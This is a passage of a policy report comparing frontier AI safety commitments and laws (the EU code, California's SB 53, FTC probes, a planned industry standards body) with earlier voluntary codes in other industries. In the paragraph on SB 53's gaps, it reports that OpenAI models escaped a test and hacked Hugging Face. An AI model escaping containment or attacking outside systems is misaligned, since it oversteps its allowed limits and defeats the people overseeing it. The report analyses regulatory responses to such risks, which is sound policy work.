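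The company still chooses its own thresholds, which was the main weakness of the Seoul text, but a regulator now sees the evidence and can dispute the choice.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

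Signing makes it easier to show compliance. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code, and may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta, which did not sign, has to prove by other means that it meets the same duties, and it can expect more requests for information. A company can leave out a chapter, as xAI did, but cannot drop individual measures as the platforms did with the disinformation code. A company that leaves out a chapter still has the legal duty behind it.

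Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will use these powers, and its slow enforcement of the Digital Services Act is not encouraging.

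### Laws that hold companies to their own policies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a lighter approach. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, and protect employees who report dangers. The law forbids false or misleading statements about whether the developer is following its framework.

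GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53's first year, explains the reasoning behind the law. AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench the wrong practice, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a way to check it.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect only in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

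| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
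| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue, for one violation in California. Delaying an important model could easily cost more than $1 million, so California's law probably influences developers more through publicity and what a lawsuit might uncover than through its fines.

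The California legislature could have passed a stronger version of SB 53. Before the final amendments, a July 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the bill as the first state law of its kind. According to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill by the time it passed. Lawmakers had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

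A company can also change the policy the law makes it follow, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can keep its more ambitious promises outside that policy. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent this. Such a law makes it harder for a company to break a promise secretly, but doesn't stop it from withdrawing one openly.

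A narrower gap became apparent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not cover the incident, and Wiener called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The incident fell outside the law partly because loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

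Enforcement has barely begun. The Midas Project alleged in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex that OpenAI had violated SB 53. The allegation gives the attorney general a reason to examine the disputed passage in OpenAI's framework, but no public case against the company appears to have followed.

California may soon replace much of the trust in SB 53 with direct control. On 18 November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended independent monitors inside AI companies, emergency powers to shut systems down, and a state power to "cap" recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains more powerful successors. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January.

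### When a broken promise is deception

American consumer law can apply to a voluntary promise even if no AI statute mentions it. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose a developer advertises that it tests every model before release to see whether it could help someone make biological weapons, and then releases one untested. The developer has made a specific claim about what it does, and a hospital or bank choosing a supplier might rely on it. "We are committed to safe AI" is too vague to prove false. Promises about the future, including many of the most important safety commitments, fall somewhere in between, because a company may sincerely intend to pause under certain conditions and later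 change its mind.

Materiality is another obstacle, because the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A safety policy may exist mainly to protect the public from a catastrophe, while the customer only wants a model that writes good code.

Even a successful case may cost the company little. Under its basic statute, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order forbidding the conduct and can seek fines if the company breaks that order. Google paid a fine over its tracking of Safari users because it was already under an order from an earlier privacy case.

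FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was at first reluctant to use these powers against AI companies. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that punishing a developer for what others might do with a general tool stretched the agency's authority, and the FTC set the order aside after he became chair. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* describes how his position changed after the Hugging Face hack. Ferguson now says existing law makes companies responsible for what their AI agents do.

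The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. News of the investigation came a day after the companies signed the Joint Commitment at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The inquiry reportedly also covers the outside evaluator METR.

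Two weeks later, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are legally enforceable requests for evidence. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did. But the FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking a safety pledge.

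Zweifel-Keegan believes that the FTC can also enforce the Joint Commitment. This is plausible for a clear factual statement, such as a company's claim that an outside auditor has checked its controls, but enforcing the many terms the text leaves undefined is harder.

States have similar consumer laws. A coalition of attorneys general was investigating OpenAI by June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). On 14 October a group of them sued the company for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The case concerns a product people use every day, so the attorneys general should find it easier to show that the claims mattered to customers than in a suit over a plan for future models.

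As with online tracking, a company can avoid a deception case by promising less, and a cautious lawyer may tell a developer to do so.

### A self-regulator modelled on Wall Street's

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for brokers and is funded by their industry. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first but would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

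Other chief executives wanted different institutions. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies and use access to advanced models to make them comply.

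FINRA is an industry body, but its power comes from federal law. The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one for general brokers. It can fine, suspend or expel its members. An expelled broker loses most of its business, whereas a chemical company expelled from Responsible Care could have kept making chemicals.

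The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private body probably could not legally exercise that much government power on its own.

Copying FINRA would leave several problems unsolved. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to banks paying for ratings of their own securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but even public members can develop conflicts of interest. An AI body would also hold secrets about every frontier model, making it a target for spies. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model is safe, whereas auditors of brokers can check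 money and trades against established rules. The council's article suggests funding safety standards from outside the industry and letting developers pay for shared testing equipment.

The number of members also affects enforcement. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so losing one has little effect on it. A body with three main funders might hesitate to punish any of them.

### The planned Standards Authority

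Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing a standards body for some time when CNN reported the talks on 14 September. Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis's essay prompted the talks and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. The talks began before Amodei publicly called on developers to coordinate their testing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work the day after CNN's report, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

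By late September the three companies had tentatively named their industry body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and they hoped to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The certification standards could settle who counts as an independent assessor under the Joint Commitment. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

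| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | SEC | A federal agency | None |
| Membership | Required by law for most brokers | Voluntary, then a condition of release in the US | Voluntary |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion from most of the business | Exclusion from the US market | Not announced |

The planned body therefore resembles FINRA in its funding and tasks but lacks the legal powers that make FINRA's members obey. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, similarly said that outside testers can find a model's flaws but "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a duty on companies to fix those flaws.

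Large business customers and insurers could supply some of the missing pressure by refusing to deal with developers that the authority had not approved. Expulsion would then harm a developer's business even without a statute. The chemical distributors' code worked this way, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations benefits from its link with an insurer. None of the reports on the Standards Authority mentions such an arrangement.

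### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers can usually share information about a security flaw or agree on how to test a model. An agreement to delay a model, limit the computing power used for research or refuse to deal with a careless rival is legally much riskier, because it resembles a cartel restricting output.

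Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that the association could not justify restricting competition by arguing that competition was dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

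Such suspicion is reasonable because an agreement to hold back technology can harm the public as well as protect it, and companies may describe harmful and protective agreements in the same way. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, and the case ended in a settlement.

FINRA has some protection from these laws because the SEC supervises it. A private AI authority would not have that protection, so it could be sued for using its strongest sanction, an organised refusal to do business with a member that broke the rules. When the three companies gave up federal oversight, they lost this possible protection as well as a source of power.

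Developers have asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can agree on limits. Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both this relief and more safety regulation, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He has also warned against listening only to the largest companies about how to regulate them. His suspicion is reasonable, since rules written by the leading developers could keep out competitors. But the two requests are consistent if a developer wants to slow down and fears both its rivals and the law. An exemption could address both concerns if it covered only specified safety measures, required a public agency to approve them and expired after a few years.

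### A model of promises backed by sanctions

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, used game theory to compare punishing all unsafe development with punishing only those who break a promise. Two developers race for a large prize. At each step they can take precautions, which cost money and slow them down, or skip them. In the main example, a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast, but it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Putting the numbers from that example into the model's formulas gives these average payoffs per step:

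| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Both careless | Careless against a careful rival | Careful against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 62 | 122 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 31 | 61 | 0.6 |

At a 60% risk, the two developers do better if both are careful (51 each) than if both are careless (31 each). But either can gain by being careless while the other is careful (61 instead of 51), so competition pushes both towards the worse result. At a 20% risk, they do better by racing.

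If the prize is large, two developers are better off as a pair being careful when the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the careless developer's speed. Competition leads them to choose care only when that chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* at 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%, and developers need some outside reason to be careful when the chance of disaster is between them.

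A regulator could punish every careless developer, but it may not know how high the risk is. If the risk is below 33%, effective punishment discourages development that benefits both developers. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to commit to safety. Those who refuse may race without penalty, while those who commit and then cheat are slowed down. Developers who commit take precautions only if their rival commits too, so a developer who refuses can't rely on a careful rival to hold back.

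This arrangement produced the better outcome in all three ranges of risk. When risk was low, most developers raced instead of committing. In much of the middle range, committing and punishing cheats was the successful strategy. The results were similar whether a rival or an outside institution imposed the penalty. Cheating persisted, however, when punishing a rival harmed the punisher nearly as much as it harmed the cheat.

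In the model, the other side can see a breach and a penalty follows. Neither is true of most frontier AI pledges. The model also has only two developers, though Han and colleagues report that the basic race works similarly with more developers, except that competition alone no longer makes any of them careful.

A more serious limitation is that a disaster in the model harms only the developer that caused it. A race with a 30% chance of disaster therefore counts as a good outcome because the two companies gain on average, even though a real disaster could kill other people. If harm to outsiders counts, society should insist on precautions at a level of risk well below 33%, and letting companies refuse to commit is much harder to defend. The model gives good reason to penalize companies for breaking promises, but not to leave companies that make no promises unregulated.

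### The regulatory threat in Washington

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licence. By July, officials were negotiating with companies over benchmarks, timelines and who could use new models at home and abroad, according to The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026).

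The government kept the resulting rules private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August meeting where the main companies tried to clear up the confusion. Secrecy may protect information about dangerous capabilities, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company has complied or whether officials treat competitors equally.

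The government had already shown that it could restrict frontier models without a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* says the decision shut down foreign access to them over security concerns. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

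Developers now have strong reason to fear the government, but that fear does not necessarily give them a reason to keep their pledges. In the inequality set out earlier, *d* is how much a company's own compliance reduces the chance of regulation. If officials act under secret rules and for changing reasons, a company cannot tell whether keeping a published promise will protect it, and it may do better to cultivate officials. In October, after accusing Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, told the whole industry to report and fix incidents immediately. That order is at least clear about what companies must do.

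Congress could pose a more predictable threat. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier developers to host outside evaluators. The new version would set a minimum federal standard and cover the risks of recursive self-improvement. Other members of both parties have announced a separate SAFE AI Act.

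OpenAI supported the earlier version of the FRONTIER Act and also asked California for a stronger SB 53. A developer that already pays for evaluators may prefer a law, because it would make competitors pay too. The usual theory of voluntary codes assumes instead that companies behave well to avoid a law. The threat of a law that binds its competitors too gives such a developer little extra reason to keep its voluntary promises, but the law itself would remove much of the advantage of breaking them. Trump would still have to sign the FRONTIER Act, unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override his veto.

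## Which conditions separate the codes that lasted from those that failed

No single condition separates the voluntary codes that lasted from those that failed. Search engines obeyed robots.txt for about 30 years without any threat of a law, while the British copyright talks collapsed even though a government chaired them. The table compares 18 cases on the seven conditions. Its last column gives adoption, compliance, effect on the harm and durability, in that order. The table omits the Dumfries House Principles because they have no signatories, and Global Privacy Control because it is a legal duty.

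| Code | Threat of a law | Few firms | Low cost or private gain | Visible breaches | Working sanction | Precise terms | Gatekeeper | Adoption; compliance; effect; durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | Unclear: mainly public hostility | No: 130 to 160 | Yes: firms set own targets | No: self-reports | No: no expulsions | No: "ongoing reduction" | No | All association members; unverified; no average cut found; lasted |
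| INPO | Yes: strict regulator | Yes: nuclear operators only | Yes: shared accident costs | Yes, to inspectors | Yes: ratings, premiums, shutdown | Yes: graded standards | Yes: insurer | All operators; slow at Peach Bottom; not isolated; lasted |
| Chemical distributors' code | Unclear | Unclear | Yes: keeps suppliers | Yes: outside audits | Yes: 12 expulsions | Unclear | Yes: chemical makers | All association members; audited; unknown; unknown |
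| British advertising (ASA) | Law already exists | No: thousands | Yes: reword the claim | Yes: public advertisements | Yes: removal, referral | Partly: rulings settle meaning | Yes: media, platforms | All advertisers; 57% to 96% in surveys; unknown; lasted |
| American advertising (NAD) | Law already exists | No | Usually: reword the claim | Yes: rivals watch | Yes: referral to the FTC | Partly: rulings settle meaning | No | Wide; 12 referrals to 143 cases; unknown; lasted |
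| Tracking opt-outs (NAI, AdChoices) | Came and went | Partly: leading networks | Yes, while few opted out | No: inside browsers and servers | Weak: broken promises only | Partly: targeting, not tracking | No: websites profit too | 90% of the business, then two members, then revival; large gaps; small; unstable |
| Do Not Track | Faded | No: much of the web | No: cost rose | Partly | No | No: disputed meaning | No | Handful of sites; poor; negligible; failed |
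| EU hate speech code, 2016–22 | Yes, until a law was certain | Yes: large platforms | Partly: more reviewers | Yes: test reports | No: publicity only | Yes: half within 24 hours | No | 96% of the market; rose, then fell; unclear; joined the law |
| EU disinformation code, 2018–25 | Yes | Yes: large platforms | Partly | Partly: self-reports | No, until audits | Partly: firms pick measures | No | 34 signatories in 2022; partial; unknown; lasted with fewer promises |
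| GIFCT | Unclear | Yes: four, then 39 | Yes: members-only database | No: closed database | Partly: entry conditions | Partly: entry rules | No | Growing; unknown; unknown; since 2017 |
| robots.txt, search engines | No | Yes: few engines | Yes: pages for visitors | Yes: server logs | No | Yes: machine-readable | No | Wide; good; unmeasured; lasted |
| robots.txt, AI crawlers | Weak: courts divided | No: many crawlers | No: lost training text | Partly: false names | Weak: blocking | Partly: fetchers disputed | Partly: Cloudflare | Mixed; 3% to 100% under a ban; unmeasured; eroding |
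| British AI copyright code | Yes, but unclear which side it favoured | Partly: many owners | No: large payments at stake | No: secret training data | No | No text | No | None; none; none; failed |
| White House pledge, 2023 | Some | Yes: 16 | Mostly cheap | Few | Weak: deception law | Mostly vague | No | 16 firms; average score 53%; unmeasured; never withdrawn |
| Seoul pledge, 2024 | Weak | Yes: 20 | Cheap to publish, costly to stop | Missing policies only | No | A date, but own thresholds | No | 20 firms; 12 policies by March 2025; unmeasured; untested |
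| Anthropic's promise to pause | Weak | One firm | Cheap at first | No: internal tests | No | No: ambiguous thresholds | No | One firm; some safeguards applied; unmeasured; dropped |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | Weak | Yes: six | Partly | No: reports to own board | No | No: "independent" undefined | No | Six firms; too early for the rest |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Law already exists | Yes | Partly: eases legal compliance | Yes, to the regulator | Yes: fines since August 2026 | Partly: own thresholds | No | Most large developers, not Meta; too early for the rest |

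Only Responsible Care has a careful estimate of its effect on the harm it was meant to reduce, and that estimate found no benefit. For most of the others, "success" can only mean that many companies signed the code, that they followed its rules, or that it survived.

### Testing the conditions one at a time

A threat of regulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a code to last, and it can lose its effect. Membership of the Network Advertising Initiative collapsed after the FTC lost interest in a privacy law. Platforms reviewed hate speech more slowly after the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, when good behaviour could no longer prevent a law. A threat seems to work best while companies believe that their conduct will decide whether they are regulated.

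Having few firms helps less than the theory predicts. Between six and 20 companies signed each of the government-brokered AI pledges, and their record is patchy. The ASA can deal with thousands of advertisers because far fewer media owners and platforms carry their advertisements. The number of gatekeepers may therefore matter more than the number of companies bound by the code.

The best predictor of a code's survival has been whether companies lose little or gain by following it. When Do Not Track, the rules for AI crawlers and Anthropic's promise to pause became more burdensome, companies refused to comply, found exceptions or rewrote the text. But a code can survive because it requires very little. Responsible Care was easy to follow, and it lasted for years without reducing pollution.

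Public visibility of breaches matters most when companies have an incentive to break a code. Members of GIFCT, a forum for sharing data on terrorist material, gain little by breaking its rules, so it has kept growing even though outsiders cannot search its database. The platforms that signed the hate speech code had more reason to neglect their promise. They still improved greatly under public testing with no formal penalty, although a German law with heavy fines was introduced in the same period and may also have contributed.

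A sanction works only if somebody finds the breach and is willing to punish it. Responsible Care could expel members but never did, while the chemical distributors' association expelled 12. The FTC penalised Google over tracking, yet large gaps remained in the online advertising industry's opt-outs.

Precise wording matters less than it seems to. The rules in a robots.txt file are more precise than almost anything else in the table, yet some AI crawlers ignore them. "Misleading" is a much vaguer term, but the ASA and NAD can rule on what it means in a particular case. Frontier safety policies also use loose terms, but nobody can rule on what those terms mean.

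None of the three codes with a strong gatekeeper is known to have collapsed, though three is a small sample. The gatekeeper also has to be stronger than the company it disciplines, as Cloudflare's retreat over Google's crawler showed.

Two patterns recur among the codes that worked. In some cases, companies benefited so much from following the code that nobody had to enforce it. In others, an outsider could see a breach, had a reason to report it, and could turn to someone able to withhold business or a licence. Where codes failed, compliance costs were high or rising, outsiders could not see breaches or agree on what counted as one, and nobody could penalise a company for breaking the code.

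### Do threats produce only signatures?

These cases suggest that companies sign codes under threat of regulation but comply with them when breaches are visible and punished. The closest numerical test is Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer's comparison of voluntary environmental programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, which they summarised in the magazine Resources (2007). Stronger incentives brought some programmes close to universal enrolment but made little difference to how much each participant improved. The energy programmes typically cut emissions by about 5%, and none reached 10%.

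Britain's climate change agreements covered about 12,000 sites, virtually all of those eligible, but seem to have achieved only modest reductions beyond business as usual. In Denmark, companies that broke an energy agreement had to repay a tax rebate in full, yet studies put the savings at between 2% and 8%. The Danish agreements had no numerical targets, so the penalty could not hold companies to a specific level of savings. The comparison covers a handful of programmes, and its "incentives" include taxes as well as threats, so it is suggestive at best.

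Short and Toffel found a similar split in data on American industrial facilities from 1993 to 2003. Companies were more likely to keep a commitment to regulate themselves when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. Companies were also more likely to keep a commitment they had made without an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because a company that signs only to escape a penalty has little interest in doing the work afterwards.

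Threats can produce real effort, however. Innes and Sam (2008) studied 33/50, the American programme on toxic emissions, and found signs that companies cut pollution in response to government enforcement, to deter boycotts and to pre-empt regulation, but no sign that they did it to attract green customers. The law already required plants to report these emissions publicly, so a company trying to avoid regulation had to show actual reductions. Threats may therefore improve conduct when outsiders can measure the result, but otherwise companies may do little more than sign up.

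### What studies of many schemes found

The broadest comparison is *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), by the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity. It covers 161 schemes, only 47 of them British, and scores each 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to three questions: whether the scheme met its targets, whether the targets were ambitious, and whether enough of the industry joined. On the first question, a scheme scored 0 if it met half its targets or fewer, and 1 if it met more than three-quarters.

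The charity then multiplied the scores, so a scheme that did badly on one question got 0 overall. An example in the study shows why it multiplied them. If half of an industry's companies join a scheme, and 80% of those cut emissions by the promised 20%, the industry's total emissions fall by only 8%, assuming the companies are the same size and the others change nothing.

By this measure 82% of the schemes scored 0. Among those assessed on each question, 64% did badly on meeting targets, 78% on ambition and 57% on participation. Schemes that governments supported with regulation, financial incentives or a credible threat of regulation did better. Of these, 34% (roughly 21 of 63) had no low score on any question assessed, compared with 8% of the rest (roughly 8 of 98). Schemes facing a threat of regulation did about as well as those with actual regulation or financial incentives.

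The gap is less certain than it looks, because "the rest" includes schemes for which the RSPB had no information about government support. The RSPB could assess only 16% of the schemes on all three questions, and it relied on industry's own reports for some of them. It also campaigns for stronger environmental protection. It acknowledges that its scores do not show what would have happened without each scheme.

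Research on public health gives even lower success rates. *Legal and regulatory instruments for NCD prevention* (Heenan, Hart and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 111 studies of rules meant to prevent non-communicable diseases (NCDs) in OECD countries, covering tobacco, alcohol, unhealthy food and pollutants.

| Who made the rules | Evaluations | At least partly effective |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 90 | 58 (64%) |
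| Industry and government together | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Industry, under government influence but without a law | 5 | 0 |
| Industry alone | 27 | 2 (7%) |

The comparison is not entirely fair to industry, because its codes mostly covered food and alcohol marketing, while government rules more often restricted where people could buy or use a product. But 22 of the 31 government rules on food also had some effect, so the subject alone does not explain the gap. Heenan and colleagues used each study's conclusion as reported, and almost half of the evaluations did not say whether anyone enforced the rules. A public health organisation set up one of the two successes credited to industry, to counter the alcohol companies' own scheme.

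The third row seems to contradict the RSPB's finding that threats help, but it covers only three separate schemes, all on reformulating food, and government influence is not the same as a credible threat. *Designing a Healthy Food Partnership* reports that companies in one such scheme, the Australian Food and Health Dialogue, faced neither a credible threat of regulation nor any consequences for missing their commitments. It describes the threat of regulation as a key driver of action in Britain, at least until the government changed in 2015.

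Other reviews find small average effects but better results from stricter schemes. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies covering more than 30,000 American firms and found that companies outside voluntary environmental programmes did 7.7% better than participants, according to a trade magazine report, Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* examined a set of case studies and called such schemes' effectiveness "often questionable". *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that companies improved their environmental performance more in programmes with stricter rules and oversight.

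In *The regulatory governance conditions that lead to food policies achieving improvements*, Ngqangashe, Friel and Schram (2022) scored 29 food policies in 13 countries on five conditions and looked for combinations shared by the successful policies. Comprehensive monitoring was present in 94% of the successful policies, and the successful combinations also lacked heavy involvement by industry in making the policy. Some of the policies were taxes and other laws, so this is indirect evidence about voluntary codes, but it supports the view that a rule needs someone independent to check it.

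### Why these patterns are uncertain

Eighteen cases are far too few to test seven conditions, which can combine in 128 ways even if each gets only a yes or no. The cases also overlap, because robots.txt appears twice and five cases cover frontier AI commitments by many of the same companies. Someone who already knows that a code lasted may also be more likely to conclude that its members gained from it.

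Famous cases attract the most research. Do Not Track left a record of years of public argument, while a dull code that worked, or one that quietly lapsed, may have left almost no record. The OECD's case studies of self-regulation have the opposite bias, towards codes that survived.

Companies also choose whether to join. The US Environmental Protection Agency praised the members of its Performance Track programme as top performers. But Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash found the members no more responsible than similar facilities outside the programme, as they explain in The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs*.

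A code can define success in a way that lets companies comply fully without improving. Platforms could review hate speech much more slowly than before and still comply with the EU code. In *A critical interrogation of the legitimacy of commercial actors*, a 2025 study of food policy partnerships, one interviewee described a large retailer that had met its targets on salt, sugar and fat before announcing them.

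### A step towards law or a substitute for it

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit of February 2025, Peter Wildeford considers voluntary commitments a normal stage in making law. Companies try out a practice and others adopt it, which gives legislators evidence that a rule would be workable. He cites aviation, where airlines' voluntary standards became the foundation of federal rules. A common practice can also affect liability before there is a statute, because courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do.

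Linda Griffin, Mozilla's head of public policy, was more suspicious of the White House pledge in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (2023). She described a promise without penalties or a watchdog as a "handshake agreement" and compared it with technology companies' earlier "efforts at deflection". Her main worry was that lawmakers would again defer to a few large companies. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) makes the more direct accusation that companies can use safety evaluations and alignment techniques to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls.

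Several codes led to laws. American toymakers' safety standard became mandatory, the two European content codes were brought under the Digital Services Act, and California now requires large developers to publish the kind of policy they promised at the Seoul summit. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) were "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". Companies that pay to follow a code may come to want a law that binds their competitors. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, about a British programme launched in 2011, notes that food retailers and manufacturers asked the government for stronger measures to create a level playing field.

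There is also good evidence that voluntary codes delay regulation. The Federal Communications Commission put its rule on phone bills on hold after the industry revised its code. In the simulation from Stanford's business school, widespread self-regulation made stricter rules much less likely. *Healthy people and healthy profits?* lists preventing or delaying regulation among the purposes of voluntary action by food companies. Even the toymakers' standard took 36 years to become law.

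Wildeford and Griffin can both be right, because a code may delay a law and later supply its content. The law may then have the same weaknesses as the code. California's law, for example, lets developers choose their own thresholds, as the Seoul pledge did. Nobody can observe whether legislators without a code would have acted sooner or written a better law.

A code is more likely to lead to a useful law if someone independent measures how well it works. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* points out that monitoring gives a government the evidence to justify stricter rules when a voluntary scheme falls short. The White House pledge did badly by this standard, since nobody was responsible for monitoring it. Outside researchers published the first systematic scores two years after the first companies signed.

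### Where frontier AI differs from the earlier cases

Frontier AI has few leading developers, which should make a code easier to negotiate and each company's conduct easier to notice. Its other features are mostly unfavourable to a code.

Restraint hurts an AI developer's business and is likely to hurt it more over time. A developer that delays a model may lose its lead to a rival only months behind. This weakens the comparison with advertising claims, GIFCT and the early years of robots.txt, where compliance was profitable or did companies little harm. Do Not Track is a closer match, because the industry turned against it as more people used the signal. But some AI safety measures still do developers little harm, and the comparison with advertising fits publishing test results better than stopping development.

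The comparison with nuclear power is weaker because AI developers have foreign rivals. An American utility that shut a reactor for repairs did not fall behind a Chinese competitor, but an American AI developer can argue that its restraint would only help companies outside the code. This is a reasonable argument against a long pause, but a much weaker one against an outside audit or better protection of model weights, which would take little time. Foreign competition is also a problem for national laws, so it does not by itself favour voluntary codes.

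Breaches of frontier AI codes mostly happen inside companies. Outsiders can test whether a released model refuses dangerous requests, but they cannot see whether the developer skipped a test, ignored a result or used an unreleased model carelessly. This makes frontier AI more like online tracking, where the industry's codes did badly, than like advertising claims. INPO is a more useful model because its inspectors go inside nuclear plants.

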